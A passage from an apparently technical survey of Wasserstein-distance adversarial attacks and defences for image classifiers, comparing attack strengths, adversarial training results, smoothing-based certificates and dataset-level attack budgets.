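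The same effect could explain the Frank–Wolfe results, because a larger radius leaves more excess brightness for the correction to spread around. Wu and colleagues say only that the correction does not seem compatible with Frank–Wolfe on this model. It is harder to explain why dual projection avoided the problem, because in their separate test of 100 MNIST images it pushed even more brightness above white than Frank–Wolfe did.

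Projected Sinkhorn shows a similar pattern at $\gamma = 1/1500$, where accuracy rises again after a radius of 0.3. Those images did not go through the correction, so the cause must be different. This setting failed numerically on the undefended model at radii of 0.4 and 0.5, and numerical error may have weakened the attack here too.

Testing the MNIST model only with the corrected Frank–Wolfe attack at radius 0.5 would give an accuracy of 39.6%, when the true figure is at most 0.6%. An evaluation should therefore run several attacks and report the lowest accuracy found at the given radius or any smaller one. Dual projection was the strongest attack on most models, but Frank–Wolfe was slightly stronger on the trained CIFAR-10 model, so it makes sense to run both.

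Combining attacks image by image is better still, counting an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 40% accuracy, the combined accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, because they may fool the classifier on different images.

### Hu and colleagues' attack against Wu and colleagues'

Neither group compared its attack with the other's, so the closest comparison comes from the MNIST model that Wong and colleagues trained, which both groups attacked. Hu and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 39% at a radius of about 0.13, while Wu and colleagues' dual projection reduced it to 1.1% at 0.1. The radii are comparable because MNIST images have only one colour channel, so dual projection looks much stronger.

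However, the test conditions differed. Hu and colleagues list 100% accuracy at the smallest radii, above the 97.3% that Wu and colleagues measured on unaltered digits, so they may have tested only a sample or excluded digits that the model already misclassified. They also report the average radius needed to fool a model, which suggests that they kept the 2019 practice of increasing the radius during the attack, leaving less time for each radius. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

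The CIFAR-10 results do not allow even a rough ranking of the attacks. The trained model kept 76% accuracy at Hu and colleagues' smallest radius, but that radius is either 0.0049 or 0.0016, depending on whether their pixel count includes the colour channels.

The two groups also define the distance differently. Hu and colleagues add up a separate distance for each colour channel, whereas Wu and colleagues divide the total transport cost by the mass of the whole image. If the channels are equally bright, Hu and colleagues' limit allows a third as much movement at the same stated radius.

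In Wu and colleagues' units, the radius could therefore be anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0049. Over that range, the same model's accuracy under dual projection falls from roughly 77% to 43%, so the two attacks could be equally strong or differ greatly in strength. Both groups released their code, so a direct test should be fairly easy, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Image-level attacks since 2021

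No later attack appears to have replaced Wu and colleagues' two attacks, dual projection and Frank–Wolfe. Some newer attacks are faster than the 2019 attack, and others define distance differently, but no published test compares any of them with those two.

Wegel and colleagues' attack on flows between neighbouring pixels is an example of the first kind. With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, it was about 160 times faster per image than the 2019 attack, but its changes were about 1.2 times larger in Wasserstein distance, so it was not stronger. Wegel and colleagues describe these as first experiments and did not evaluate the attack thoroughly.

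Subramanyam's attack is also designed to be fast, using ten gradient steps and ten Sinkhorn rounds. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 61.6% to 3.35%. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' trained model to 0% and that of Hu and colleagues' trained model to 4.66%.

These last two numbers are listed again as the results for Wong and colleagues' and Hu and colleagues' attacks in a table meant to compare attacks on a standard model. The table therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. Subramanyam cites dual projection but did not test against it, and the unbalanced distance would make a comparison at equal radius difficult anyway.

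Two papers from 2021 changed what the distance measures or how the attack uses it. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* compares the distributions of small patches within two images, because how far pixel brightness moves may be a poor measure of similarity when patches change places. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* describes an attack that changes an image's features inside a decoder, a network that generates images. This attack tries to keep the Wasserstein distance small instead of searching within a fixed radius. Neither attack is directly comparable to dual projection, because they solve different problems.

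Some researchers kept using the 2019 attack after stronger ones existed. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) applies it to part of ImageNet at a radius of 0.1, with up to 400 iterations, to test methods for recovering the original image. The methods did worse against it than against $\ell_p$ attacks. If the experiment also kept the 2019 value of $\gamma$, which is far larger than the values Wu and colleagues needed on ImageNet, the attack probably left much of its budget unused.

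*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses dual projection instead, on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against $\ell_p$ attacks. An image counts as correct only if the classifier also survives the kind of attack used in training:

| Training | Unaltered images | Radius 0.007 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 88.5 | 45.8 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$ with penalty | 85.2 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
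| $\ell_\infty$ | 82.8 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ with penalty | 72.9 | 29.5 | 20.9 |

The penalty discourages the model from giving very different outputs for images within the same $\ell_p$ ball. All four models did far better than Wu and colleagues' undefended classifier, which had 3.4% accuracy even at the smaller radius of 0.005.

The second row looks suspicious, though. That model lost less than 1 point at a larger radius, while the $\ell_2$ model without the penalty lost 14. The penalty may work unusually well, or dual projection may have got stuck. A Frank–Wolfe run on the same model would help tell which.

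These classifiers were ResNet-18s, a small design from 2015. No one appears to have published a test of an image-level Wasserstein attack on current vision models, such as large vision transformers or models that handle both images and text. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) tests more recent robust classifiers, but with a dataset-level attack, which can use more of its budget on some images than on others.

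## Can models be defended?

Training on strong attacks makes a classifier fairly resistant to Wasserstein attacks at small radii. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the resistance rarely extends to natural changes such as shifts and rotations. Mathematical guarantees also exist, but they cover much smaller radii.

### Training with a growing radius

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version, so that the model learns to classify that version correctly. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the aim is

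$$\min_\theta \ \sum_{(x,y)} \ \max_{z \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ \text{loss}_\theta(z, y) .$$

Adversarial training uses the attack for the inner maximisation and ordinary training for the outer minimisation. For a neural network, the attack only approximates the inner maximum, so training lowers the loss on the images that the attack finds. The loss on other images in the Wasserstein ball may stay as high as before.

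Wong and colleagues let the radius grow during each attack. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.01 and rises by a factor of 1.5 after every five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or after 50 steps, when the radius has reached 0.38. On MNIST the radius grows from 0.1 to 2.1 in the same way.

Stopping at the first successful attack is meant to avoid a "robustness cliff", where a model trained at one fixed radius resists attacks up to that radius but fails just beyond it. It also avoids training the model on images altered so much that no classifier could label them correctly.

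At a radius of 0.1, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 76% accuracy under the 2019 attack, compared with 3% for the standard model. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was lower, at 80.7% compared with 94.7%. But the 76% was mostly due to the weakness of the attack. Hu and colleagues later reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 20% at a radius no larger than 0.1.

### Training on stronger attacks

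Wu and colleagues trained new models on their Frank–Wolfe attack, which suits training because it needs few steps and each step is fast. They used a fixed radius of 0.3 and 40 steps on MNIST, and a radius of 0.005 and at most 30 steps on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest accuracy under their two pixel-range-corrected attacks, in percent. The three radii are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on MNIST and a hundredth of that on CIFAR-10:

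| Model | Unaltered images | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 98.9 | 63.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 95.8 | 92.5 | 80.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.8 | 30.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 72.4 | 55.5 | 41.2 |
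| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 82.6 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 56.8 |

On MNIST, whether adversarial training works at all depends on the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, training with the stronger attack raises accuracy under attack by about 16 percentage points at the largest radius, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two training schemes also used different radii. The 2019 CIFAR-10 model may have used some of its capacity to resist changes far larger than those in the test. A fair comparison would train both models on the same radii and change only the attack.

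The new MNIST model's accuracy falls gradually beyond its training radius of 0.3, to 70.7% at 0.4 and 59.7% at 0.5. The model also resists projected Sinkhorn, which was not used in its training. Its accuracy against that attack is 90.5% at radius 0.5 with the original $\gamma$, compared with 86.5% for the model trained on projected Sinkhorn.

The results for the two new attacks show a weaker sign of overfitting to the training attack. At radius 0.5, the MNIST model keeps 66.8% accuracy under Frank–Wolfe, its training attack, and 59.7% under dual projection. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 62.6% and 56.8%. Dual projection is usually a little stronger anyway, so the gap may have nothing to do with overfitting.

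Larger training radii were a problem. Wu and colleagues also tried 0.4 and 0.5 on MNIST, and training collapsed both times.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Hu and colleagues trained on their own attack, with looser stopping thresholds and a radius that grew exponentially from 0.1 to 10.

Under this attack, the new MNIST model kept 81% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13 and 67% at about 0.26, while the 2019 model kept 39% and 8%. On CIFAR-10, at the corresponding settings, the new model kept 52% and 43%, compared with 20% and 9% for the 2019 model.

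In one comparison, however, the 2019 model did better than the new one, at large radii under the 2019 attack. Hu and colleagues think the older model had overfitted to that attack. They compare this to catastrophic overfitting, a known failure in which a model trained on the single-step fast gradient sign method can suddenly become very good at resisting that method while losing its resistance to PGD. Using larger models did not close the gap.

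The explanation fits the table above, where training on projected Sinkhorn left an MNIST model weaker than an undefended one. It also means the new model's lower score under the old attack is no reason to prefer the old model.

The CIFAR-10 result needs a stronger test, though. Accuracy stayed at 43% while the radius grew eightfold, from the second-smallest value to the largest. A larger ball gives the attacker many more images to choose from, so a curve this flat suggests the attack had stopped making progress. Dual projection would be a good check, but Wu and colleagues did not test these models.

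### Shifts, rotations and blur

Part of the case for the Wasserstein threat model was that it covers natural changes. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether their trained models handle such changes better than standard ones. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Change | MNIST, standard | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
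| shift by 5% of the width | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| rotation by 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| blur 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| blur 5 pixels wide | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| blur 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

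On CIFAR-10, training nearly doubled accuracy under blur at widths 3 and 5 and raised it by 6.5 points for the largest rotation. In most other cases the trained model did worse.

Much of that deficit existed before the images were changed. The trained CIFAR-10 model starts about 10 points behind the standard model, but loses only 3 more points when images are rotated by 10°, while the standard model loses 8. Training made the model less sensitive to rotation, but not by enough to make up for its lower starting point. On MNIST, the trained model loses more than the standard one under every rotation.

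Entropic regularisation might explain the result for blur, because it may have left the attacked images used in training somewhat blurred. But then training should have helped with blur on MNIST too, and it made performance on blurred images worse there.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor transfer. One is that the defence covers too small a radius. A 5% shift of an MNIST digit has an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0, and at about that radius their trained model keeps only 14% accuracy under attack. A model that could resist every change of that size would resist small shifts too, but the collapsed training runs at 0.4 and 0.5 suggest that such a model is a long way off.

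The other explanation is that the threat model is too broad, because it includes many changes that are far less smooth than natural ones. Besides limiting the variance of movement, as discussed earlier, they suggest blurring the gradient before each attack step so that the attack favours smooth changes. They tested neither idea.

Local transport plans also limit adversarial training. A 5-by-5 window rules out shifts of more than two pixels on a black background, so an attack that uses it could never produce the two larger MNIST shifts during training, however large the radius.

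The window can't be the whole explanation either, since the 5% shift does fit inside it and training brought no gain there.

### Why interval bounds say nothing

A model's measured accuracy under attack may fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no image within some radius of the original changes the model's answer.

Many certificates for $\ell_\infty$ balls rest on interval bounds. The certifier starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take and uses them to compute the range of every unit, layer by layer. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the certifier needs the range of a unit's input to bound its output.

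In an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, each pixel has a narrow interval of possible values. Wong and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein ball gives useless intervals. In the earlier CIFAR-10 photograph, whose budget is 7.7 at a radius of 0.005, a single move with a transport cost of 0.5 can turn any pixel black or white, so every pixel's interval runs from 0 to 1.

The attacker can make only about 15 such moves in total, but the intervals bound each pixel separately, without this shared limit. Together they allow every possible image, including a completely white one. No useful classifier gives the same answer for all of them, so the certificate always fails. The photograph's radius would have to be about 0.00002 for the intervals to be as narrow as those of the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

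Another part of the usual method does carry over. Some certificates need the point in the ball that minimises a linear function, and Wong and colleagues show that a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can find it. However, these certificates also need intervals for the ReLU units, and those intervals are the obstacle.

### Describing a change by its flows

Levine and Feizi got around this by describing images in terms of how much brightness flows between adjacent pixels. In this description, a Wasserstein ball becomes an ordinary $\ell_1$ ball.

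A single row of pixels shows the idea. Let $f_i$ be the net amount that crosses from pixel $i$ to pixel $i+1$, with a negative value for flow in the other direction. Each pixel of the new image $z$ gains what arrives from the left and loses what leaves to the right:

$$z_i = x_i + f_{i-1} - f_i, \qquad f_0 = f_n = 0 .$$

Adding up the first $i$ of these equations gives

$$f_i = \sum_{j \le i} x_j - \sum_{j \le i} z_j .$$

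So exactly one set of flows leads from $x$ to $z$. The sum of their absolute values, $\|f\|_1$, is the Wasserstein distance, by the one-dimensional formula used earlier for the six-pixel strip.

Changing (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) moves nothing across the first boundary and 0.25 across the second, so the flows are (0, 0.25) and the distance is 0.25. The wasteful plan for the same change, which moved a total of 0.75 across the boundaries, gives the same flows because its two movements across the first boundary cancel.

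An image $x$ can be described by the flows $f^x$ that produce it from a fixed reference image, which can be any image. Flows add up, so the flows from $x$ to another image $z$ are $f^z - f^x$. The Wasserstein distance between two images is therefore the $\ell_1$ distance between their flows.

A two-dimensional image has horizontal and vertical flows, and they are no longer unique. For example, sending 0.1 around a square of four pixels changes no pixel but adds 0.4 to the sum. The distance is then the smallest sum that works:

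$$W(x,z) = \min_{f:\ x \to z} \|f\|_1 .$$

Here $W$ measures distance along rows and columns. To show that the two sides are equal, we can split each move in the optimal transport plan into steps between adjacent pixels. A move over a distance of three becomes three flows, so the flows add up to the plan's cost, or less if some cancel. In the other direction, we can trace any set of flows along paths from the pixels that lose brightness to those that gain it, which gives a plan whose cost is at most the sum of the flows.

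### Adding noise to the flows

With the problem in this form, Levine and Feizi could use randomised smoothing, which already provided certificates for $\ell_1$ balls. The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of an image, labels each one with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label. Wasserstein smoothing adds Laplace noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the flows instead of the pixels.

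The proof uses only the shape of the Laplace distribution, whose density at $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{2}\,|t|/\sigma}$. If an attacker changes the flows by a total of $\rho$, the density of any noisy outcome changes by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma}$. The share of votes for each label can then rise or fall by at most this factor.

Let $p$ be the leading label's share. No rival has more than $1 - p$. In the worst case the leader's share shrinks by the full factor while a rival's grows by it, so the leader stays ahead if

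$$p \ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma}\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho \ \le\ \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}} \log \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

The attacks use straight-line distance, and a path along rows and columns can be up to $\sqrt{2}$ times longer. Dividing the certified radius for row-and-column distance by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a certified radius of $\frac{\sigma}{4} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ against these attacks.

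This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for any classifier. But it requires an estimate of $p$, which Levine and Feizi obtained from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. For colour images, they added noise to each channel separately.

### How small the proven radii are

More noise increases the radius for a given vote share but makes the images harder to classify. The median certified radius in the table is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a proven and correct label:

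| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 |

The best MNIST radius allows the attacker to move 1.3% of the image's brightness by one pixel. For the CIFAR-10 photograph, the best radius gives a budget of 0.34, enough to move about a third of one white pixel's brightness to a neighbouring pixel in one colour channel. Achieving even this radius reduced accuracy to 77.6%.

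At the lowest noise levels, the number of samples limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9997. The formula then gives 0.0101 for $\sigma = 0.005$ and 0.000101 for $\sigma = 0.00005$, which are the medians in the table. Because the radius depends on a logarithm, ten times as many samples would raise the first limit only to 0.0130.

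Adding noise to the flows works better than adding it to the pixels. Every Wasserstein ball lies inside an $\ell_1$ ball of twice the radius, so smoothing the pixels also gives a certificate, but the best median certificate on MNIST was 0.0062. The formulas account for a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in the difference, and the rest arises because the ordinary classifier is more accurate on images with noisy flows. At $\sigma = 0.01$ it correctly labelled 95.0% of those images and 89.3% of images with noisy pixels.

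Levine and Feizi explain this with a square patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels whose total brightness matters to the classifier. Noise on the pixels gives that total a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. Noise on the flows gives it a variance of $4k\sigma^2$, because flows inside the patch just move brightness around within it, and only flows across its border change the total. For a patch 10 pixels wide, the variance is $100\sigma^2$ with pixel noise and $40\sigma^2$ with flow noise.

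### The gap between proof and attack

Levine and Feizi also ran the 2019 attack against their smoothed classifiers. The median radius at which it succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. Either the certificate is far too loose or the attack is far too weak, and they called for work on both.

The weakness of the original attack was certainly part of the problem. Hu and colleagues' version fooled a standard MNIST model at less than a third of the radius the original needed. If the smoothed model lost robustness in the same proportion, the gap would shrink to about thirtyfold. Nobody seems to have published a test of dual projection or Frank–Wolfe on a smoothed classifier.

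The comparison with other defences is doubtful for the same reason. Under the 2019 attack, smoothing beat the standard, binarised and $\ell_\infty$-certified MNIST models at every radius, but lost to Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained model at large radii. That model later turned out to have almost no resistance to dual projection, so its lead is weak evidence that it is more robust. The certified radii are unaffected because they hold against any attack.

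### Later certificates

Part of the caution in the certificate is easy to remove. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) contains a tighter bound for Laplace noise. In the notation above, the leading label keeps more than half of the votes as long as

$$\rho \ <\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}} \log \frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

For vote shares close to 1, this is nearly twice the earlier radius. The MNIST median of 0.0132 corresponds to a vote share of about 99.5%. At that share, the new formula gives 0.023 after the same conversion to straight-line distance. The CIFAR-10 median would rise from 0.00022 to about 0.00038. Neither increase requires new training or more samples.

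Other types of noise might work even better. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) reports larger $\ell_1$ certificates from a scheme that computes the vote shares exactly. Exact computation would also remove the limit set by sampling. The scheme could in principle be adapted to flows, but no test of this seems to have been published.

Wegel and colleagues analysed the network directly, without adding noise. The perturbed image is a linear function of the flow, so the flow can be absorbed into the network's first layer. If that layer gives weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ to two adjacent pixels, its weight on the flow from $i$ to $j$ is $w_j - w_i$. Any existing certifier for $\ell_1$ balls can then be applied to the resulting network.

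This also avoids the useless pixel intervals. When the flows change by a total of $\rho$, the input to a first-layer unit changes by at most $\rho$ times that unit's largest flow weight. The certifier can compute this range directly, without bounding each pixel's brightness.

On 100 MNIST images and a three-layer network, the certified radii were about four times those from smoothing. Some of this difference could come from how distance is measured, because Wegel and colleagues measure it along rows and columns, while the published radii for smoothing use straight-line distance. The average radius over the test images hardly changed between six reference images, but the best reference differed between test images, and keeping the largest radius for each one improved the results substantially.

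The certifier's drawback is that its bounds become much looser with every layer, whereas smoothing works equally well for a network of any depth. Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general, and a three-layer network is much shallower than the models people use for photographs.

Results from one-dimensional data suggest that the geometry of images is not the only obstacle to defending models. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) applied Wasserstein smoothing to heart recordings that had already fooled a classifier. For such data, the flows are unique and the Wasserstein ball is exactly an $\ell_1$ ball of flows. Smoothing restored some accuracy when the changes were small, but helped little beyond a distance of 0.06, where the altered recordings still looked much like the originals.

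Some later work that uses the Wasserstein distance defends against a different adversary, one who spreads a single perturbation budget over a whole dataset. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) provides certificates against this adversary, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) provides a training method.

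## What if the budget covers a whole dataset?

The term "Wasserstein attack" also refers to a second kind of attack, which moves whole images instead of the brightness within them. The attacker changes each test image as in an ordinary $\ell_p$ attack, but the Wasserstein distance limits how far the images move on average, so the attacker can leave some images alone and change others a lot. The first optimisers for this problem wasted much of their budget, as did those for the image-level attacks.

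### From pixels to images

The definition of the distance stays the same, but the points are now $N$ test images, each with a mass of $1/N$, instead of pixels. The cost of moving mass from one image to another is an ordinary distance $d$ between them, usually $\ell_\infty$. Changing a label has infinite cost, so every altered image keeps its original label. If the attacker replaces each image $x_i$ with $z_i$, the limit is

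$$\Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i, z_i)^p \Big)^{1/p} \le \epsilon .$$

The order $p$ controls how unevenly the attacker can distribute the budget across images, and is independent of the choice of norm for $d$. At $p = 1$, the left side is the average of the distances. At $p = 2$, it is the root mean square, so large changes use up the budget faster. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest distance matters, and the constraint becomes the usual per-image one, that no image may move by more than $\epsilon$.

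If every image moves by at most $\epsilon$, the average is at most $\epsilon$ too. An attacker with a finite $p$ can therefore use every attack available to a per-image attacker, as well as others.

This threat model comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the model that performs best under the worst distribution in some set. With $P$ for the original distribution and $Q$ for the attacked one, the problem is

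$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q:\ W_p(P,Q) \le \epsilon} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q} \left[ \text{loss}_\theta(x, y) \right] .$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case $p = \infty$.

### A four-image example

Suppose a test set has four images, all correctly classified, and their nearest misclassified images lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a per-image limit of 0.1, the attacker can fool the model only on the first image, so the error is 25%.

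With an average budget of 0.1 and $p = 1$, the attacker has a total of 0.4 to use across the four images. Moving the first two uses 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is a quarter of the amount required to move the third image, so the attacker moves a quarter of its mass. The error is $(1 + 1 + 0.25)/4 = 56.25\%$.

At $p = 2$, the four images need amounts equal to their squared distances, 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, and the total budget is $4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$. The first image uses 0.01, leaving 0.03, which covers three quarters of what the second needs.

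| Budget of 0.1 | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| per image ($p = \infty$) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| average, $p = 2$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 43.75% |
| average, $p = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 56.25% |

If an attack moves a quarter of an image's probability mass, the attacked distribution contains both the original image, with three quarters of that mass, and the altered one, with the other quarter. In practice, an attacker could alter the image one time in four.

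An average budget also allows some very large changes. No two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are more than 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attacker could therefore replace about 3% of the test images with any other images if $p = 1$, or about 0.1% if $p = 2$. If the attacker replaced a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the label would still be "cat", and a model that correctly answered "dog" would be marked wrong.

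### A gradient attack on the whole dataset

Early work used this threat model to design training methods, but tested the trained models with ordinary per-image attacks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed what they believe was the first attack to use the shared budget.

Their step follows from a first-order approximation. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at image $i$, and let $\|g_i\|_*$ be the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. For $\ell_\infty$ distance, this is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Moving image $i$ by a distance $t_i$ in the best direction raises its loss by about $t_i \|g_i\|_*$, so the attacker has to solve

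$$\max_{t \ge 0} \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_i t_i \|g_i\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N} \sum_i t_i^p \le \epsilon^p .$$

With a Lagrange multiplier on the budget, setting the derivative to zero shows that $t_i$ is proportional to $\|g_i\|_*^{1/(p-1)}$. At $p = 2$ this gives

$$t_i = \epsilon \, \frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon}, \qquad \Upsilon = \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \|g_i\|_*^2 \Big)^{1/2} .$$

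For example, if two images have gradient sizes 1 and 3 and the budget is 0.1, then $\Upsilon$ is about 2.24, and the attacker moves the first image by 0.045 and the second by 0.134. The average loss rises by $\epsilon \Upsilon$, or about 0.224, compared with 0.2 if both images moved by 0.1. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ goes to zero, so every image moves by $\epsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$ distance, this is the fast gradient sign method.

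The full attack, W-PGD, repeats smaller steps of this kind. If the images have moved too far on average, it multiplies every displacement by the same factor to bring the average back to $\epsilon$. This rescaling is an exact projection for $\ell_2$ distances and $p = 2$, because the constraint is then a single $\ell_2$ ball over all the pixels of all the images. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, it gives an allowed point but generally not the nearest one. W-PGD also pairs each image with its own altered version instead of searching for a matching with a smaller distance. This can only overstate the distance, so the attack stays within its budget.

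### Budget spent on images the model already gets wrong

The choice of loss mattered more than the step. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. It keeps rising after the model misclassifies an image, and its gradient is often largest on such images. An attack that follows this gradient uses much of its budget on images that the model already gets wrong, which does not lower accuracy further.

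Bai and colleagues therefore modified a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If $s_k$ is the model's score for label $k$, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

$$\text{DLR} = - \frac{s_y - \max_{k \ne y} s_k}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}, \qquad \text{ReDLR} = \min(\text{DLR},\ 0) .$$

The DLR loss is negative while the model classifies an image correctly. ReDLR equals DLR until the model misclassifies the image and is constant after that, so its gradient is zero and the attack uses no more of its budget on that image.

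They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks. The per-image results come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Budget | Per-image, AutoAttack | $p = 2$, cross-entropy | $p = 2$, DLR | $p = 2$, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
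| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 61.7 |

The 79.0% must result from an optimisation failure. Every image that AutoAttack found is also allowed at $p = 2$, so the true average accuracy there cannot be above 57.7%.

Bai and colleagues also derive a quick estimate that needs no iterative attack. If $V$ is the average loss on all images and $V_{\text{wrong}}$ the average on misclassified ones, then for small budgets the model keeps at least about

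$$1 - \frac{\epsilon \Upsilon}{V_{\text{wrong}} - V}$$

of its correct answers. This takes at most about 1.5 seconds per 100 images, while AutoAttack took between 3 and 39 minutes, depending on the network. But the formula relies on the loss being close to linear. At a per-image radius of 8/255, the supposed lower bound for some networks was higher than the accuracy AutoAttack left them with.

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applies the same approach outside image classification, attacking networks that choose trades to offset the risk of a financial option. These networks often learn from simulated price paths, and real prices follow a somewhat different distribution, so a limit on the average change across paths is more natural than a limit on each path. One version of the attack treats each path's share of the budget and the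 direction of its change as separate unknowns.

### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, tackle the same waste with an entropy term. Their attack combines the two meanings of "Wasserstein attack". Each image has its own transport plan $\Pi^{(i)}$, which moves brightness between pixels, but all the plans share one average budget:

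$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j,k} \Pi^{(i)}_{jk} C_{jk} \le \epsilon .$$

Each iteration solves the same entropy-regularised linear problem as the oracle in Wu and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe attack, but uses a single multiplier $\psi$, found by Newton steps, for the whole dataset. Partial Sinkhorn is so named because it fixes only the row sums.

The theory assumes that the loss is a convex function of the image, which is true for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. The experiments satisfy this assumption. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the attack without the entropy term pushed many misclassified points to extreme positions, while the attack with it took points that were near the decision boundary and moved them just across. On MNIST, Bertolace and colleagues attacked linear classifiers that separate 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. At the same average absolute change per image, Partial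 Sinkhorn lowered accuracy more than the fast gradient sign method, especially when the changes were small.

That is a weak baseline, since a single sign step is inefficient when the comparison counts total change. Bertolace and colleagues did not compare their attack with W-PGD. The entropy term is also poorly targeted, because it depends only on the transport plan and so discourages concentrated movement whether or not the model already misclassifies the image. ReDLR addresses this problem directly.

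### Search first, then allocate the mass

Even with ReDLR, W-PGD can waste budget on images that never cross the decision boundary. In the four-image example, moving every image by 0.1 uses up the whole average budget, but only the first image fools the model, so the 0.3 used on the other three is wasted.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025, revised 2026) avoids this by splitting the attack into two stages. The first searches for a misclassified image as close as possible to each original:

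1. Pick the wrong labels with the highest scores: three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ten on ImageNet.
2. For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps of length $\epsilon/4$ in the direction that most raises its score relative to the correct label's.
3. When the model first makes a mistake, bisect eight times between the last correct image and the first wrong one.
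4. Keep the closest misclassified image found.

The second stage decides which of these moves to pay for. Let $w_{i,z}$ be the mass that goes from image $i$ to candidate $z$, where the candidates include the original image itself. The attacker solves the linear program

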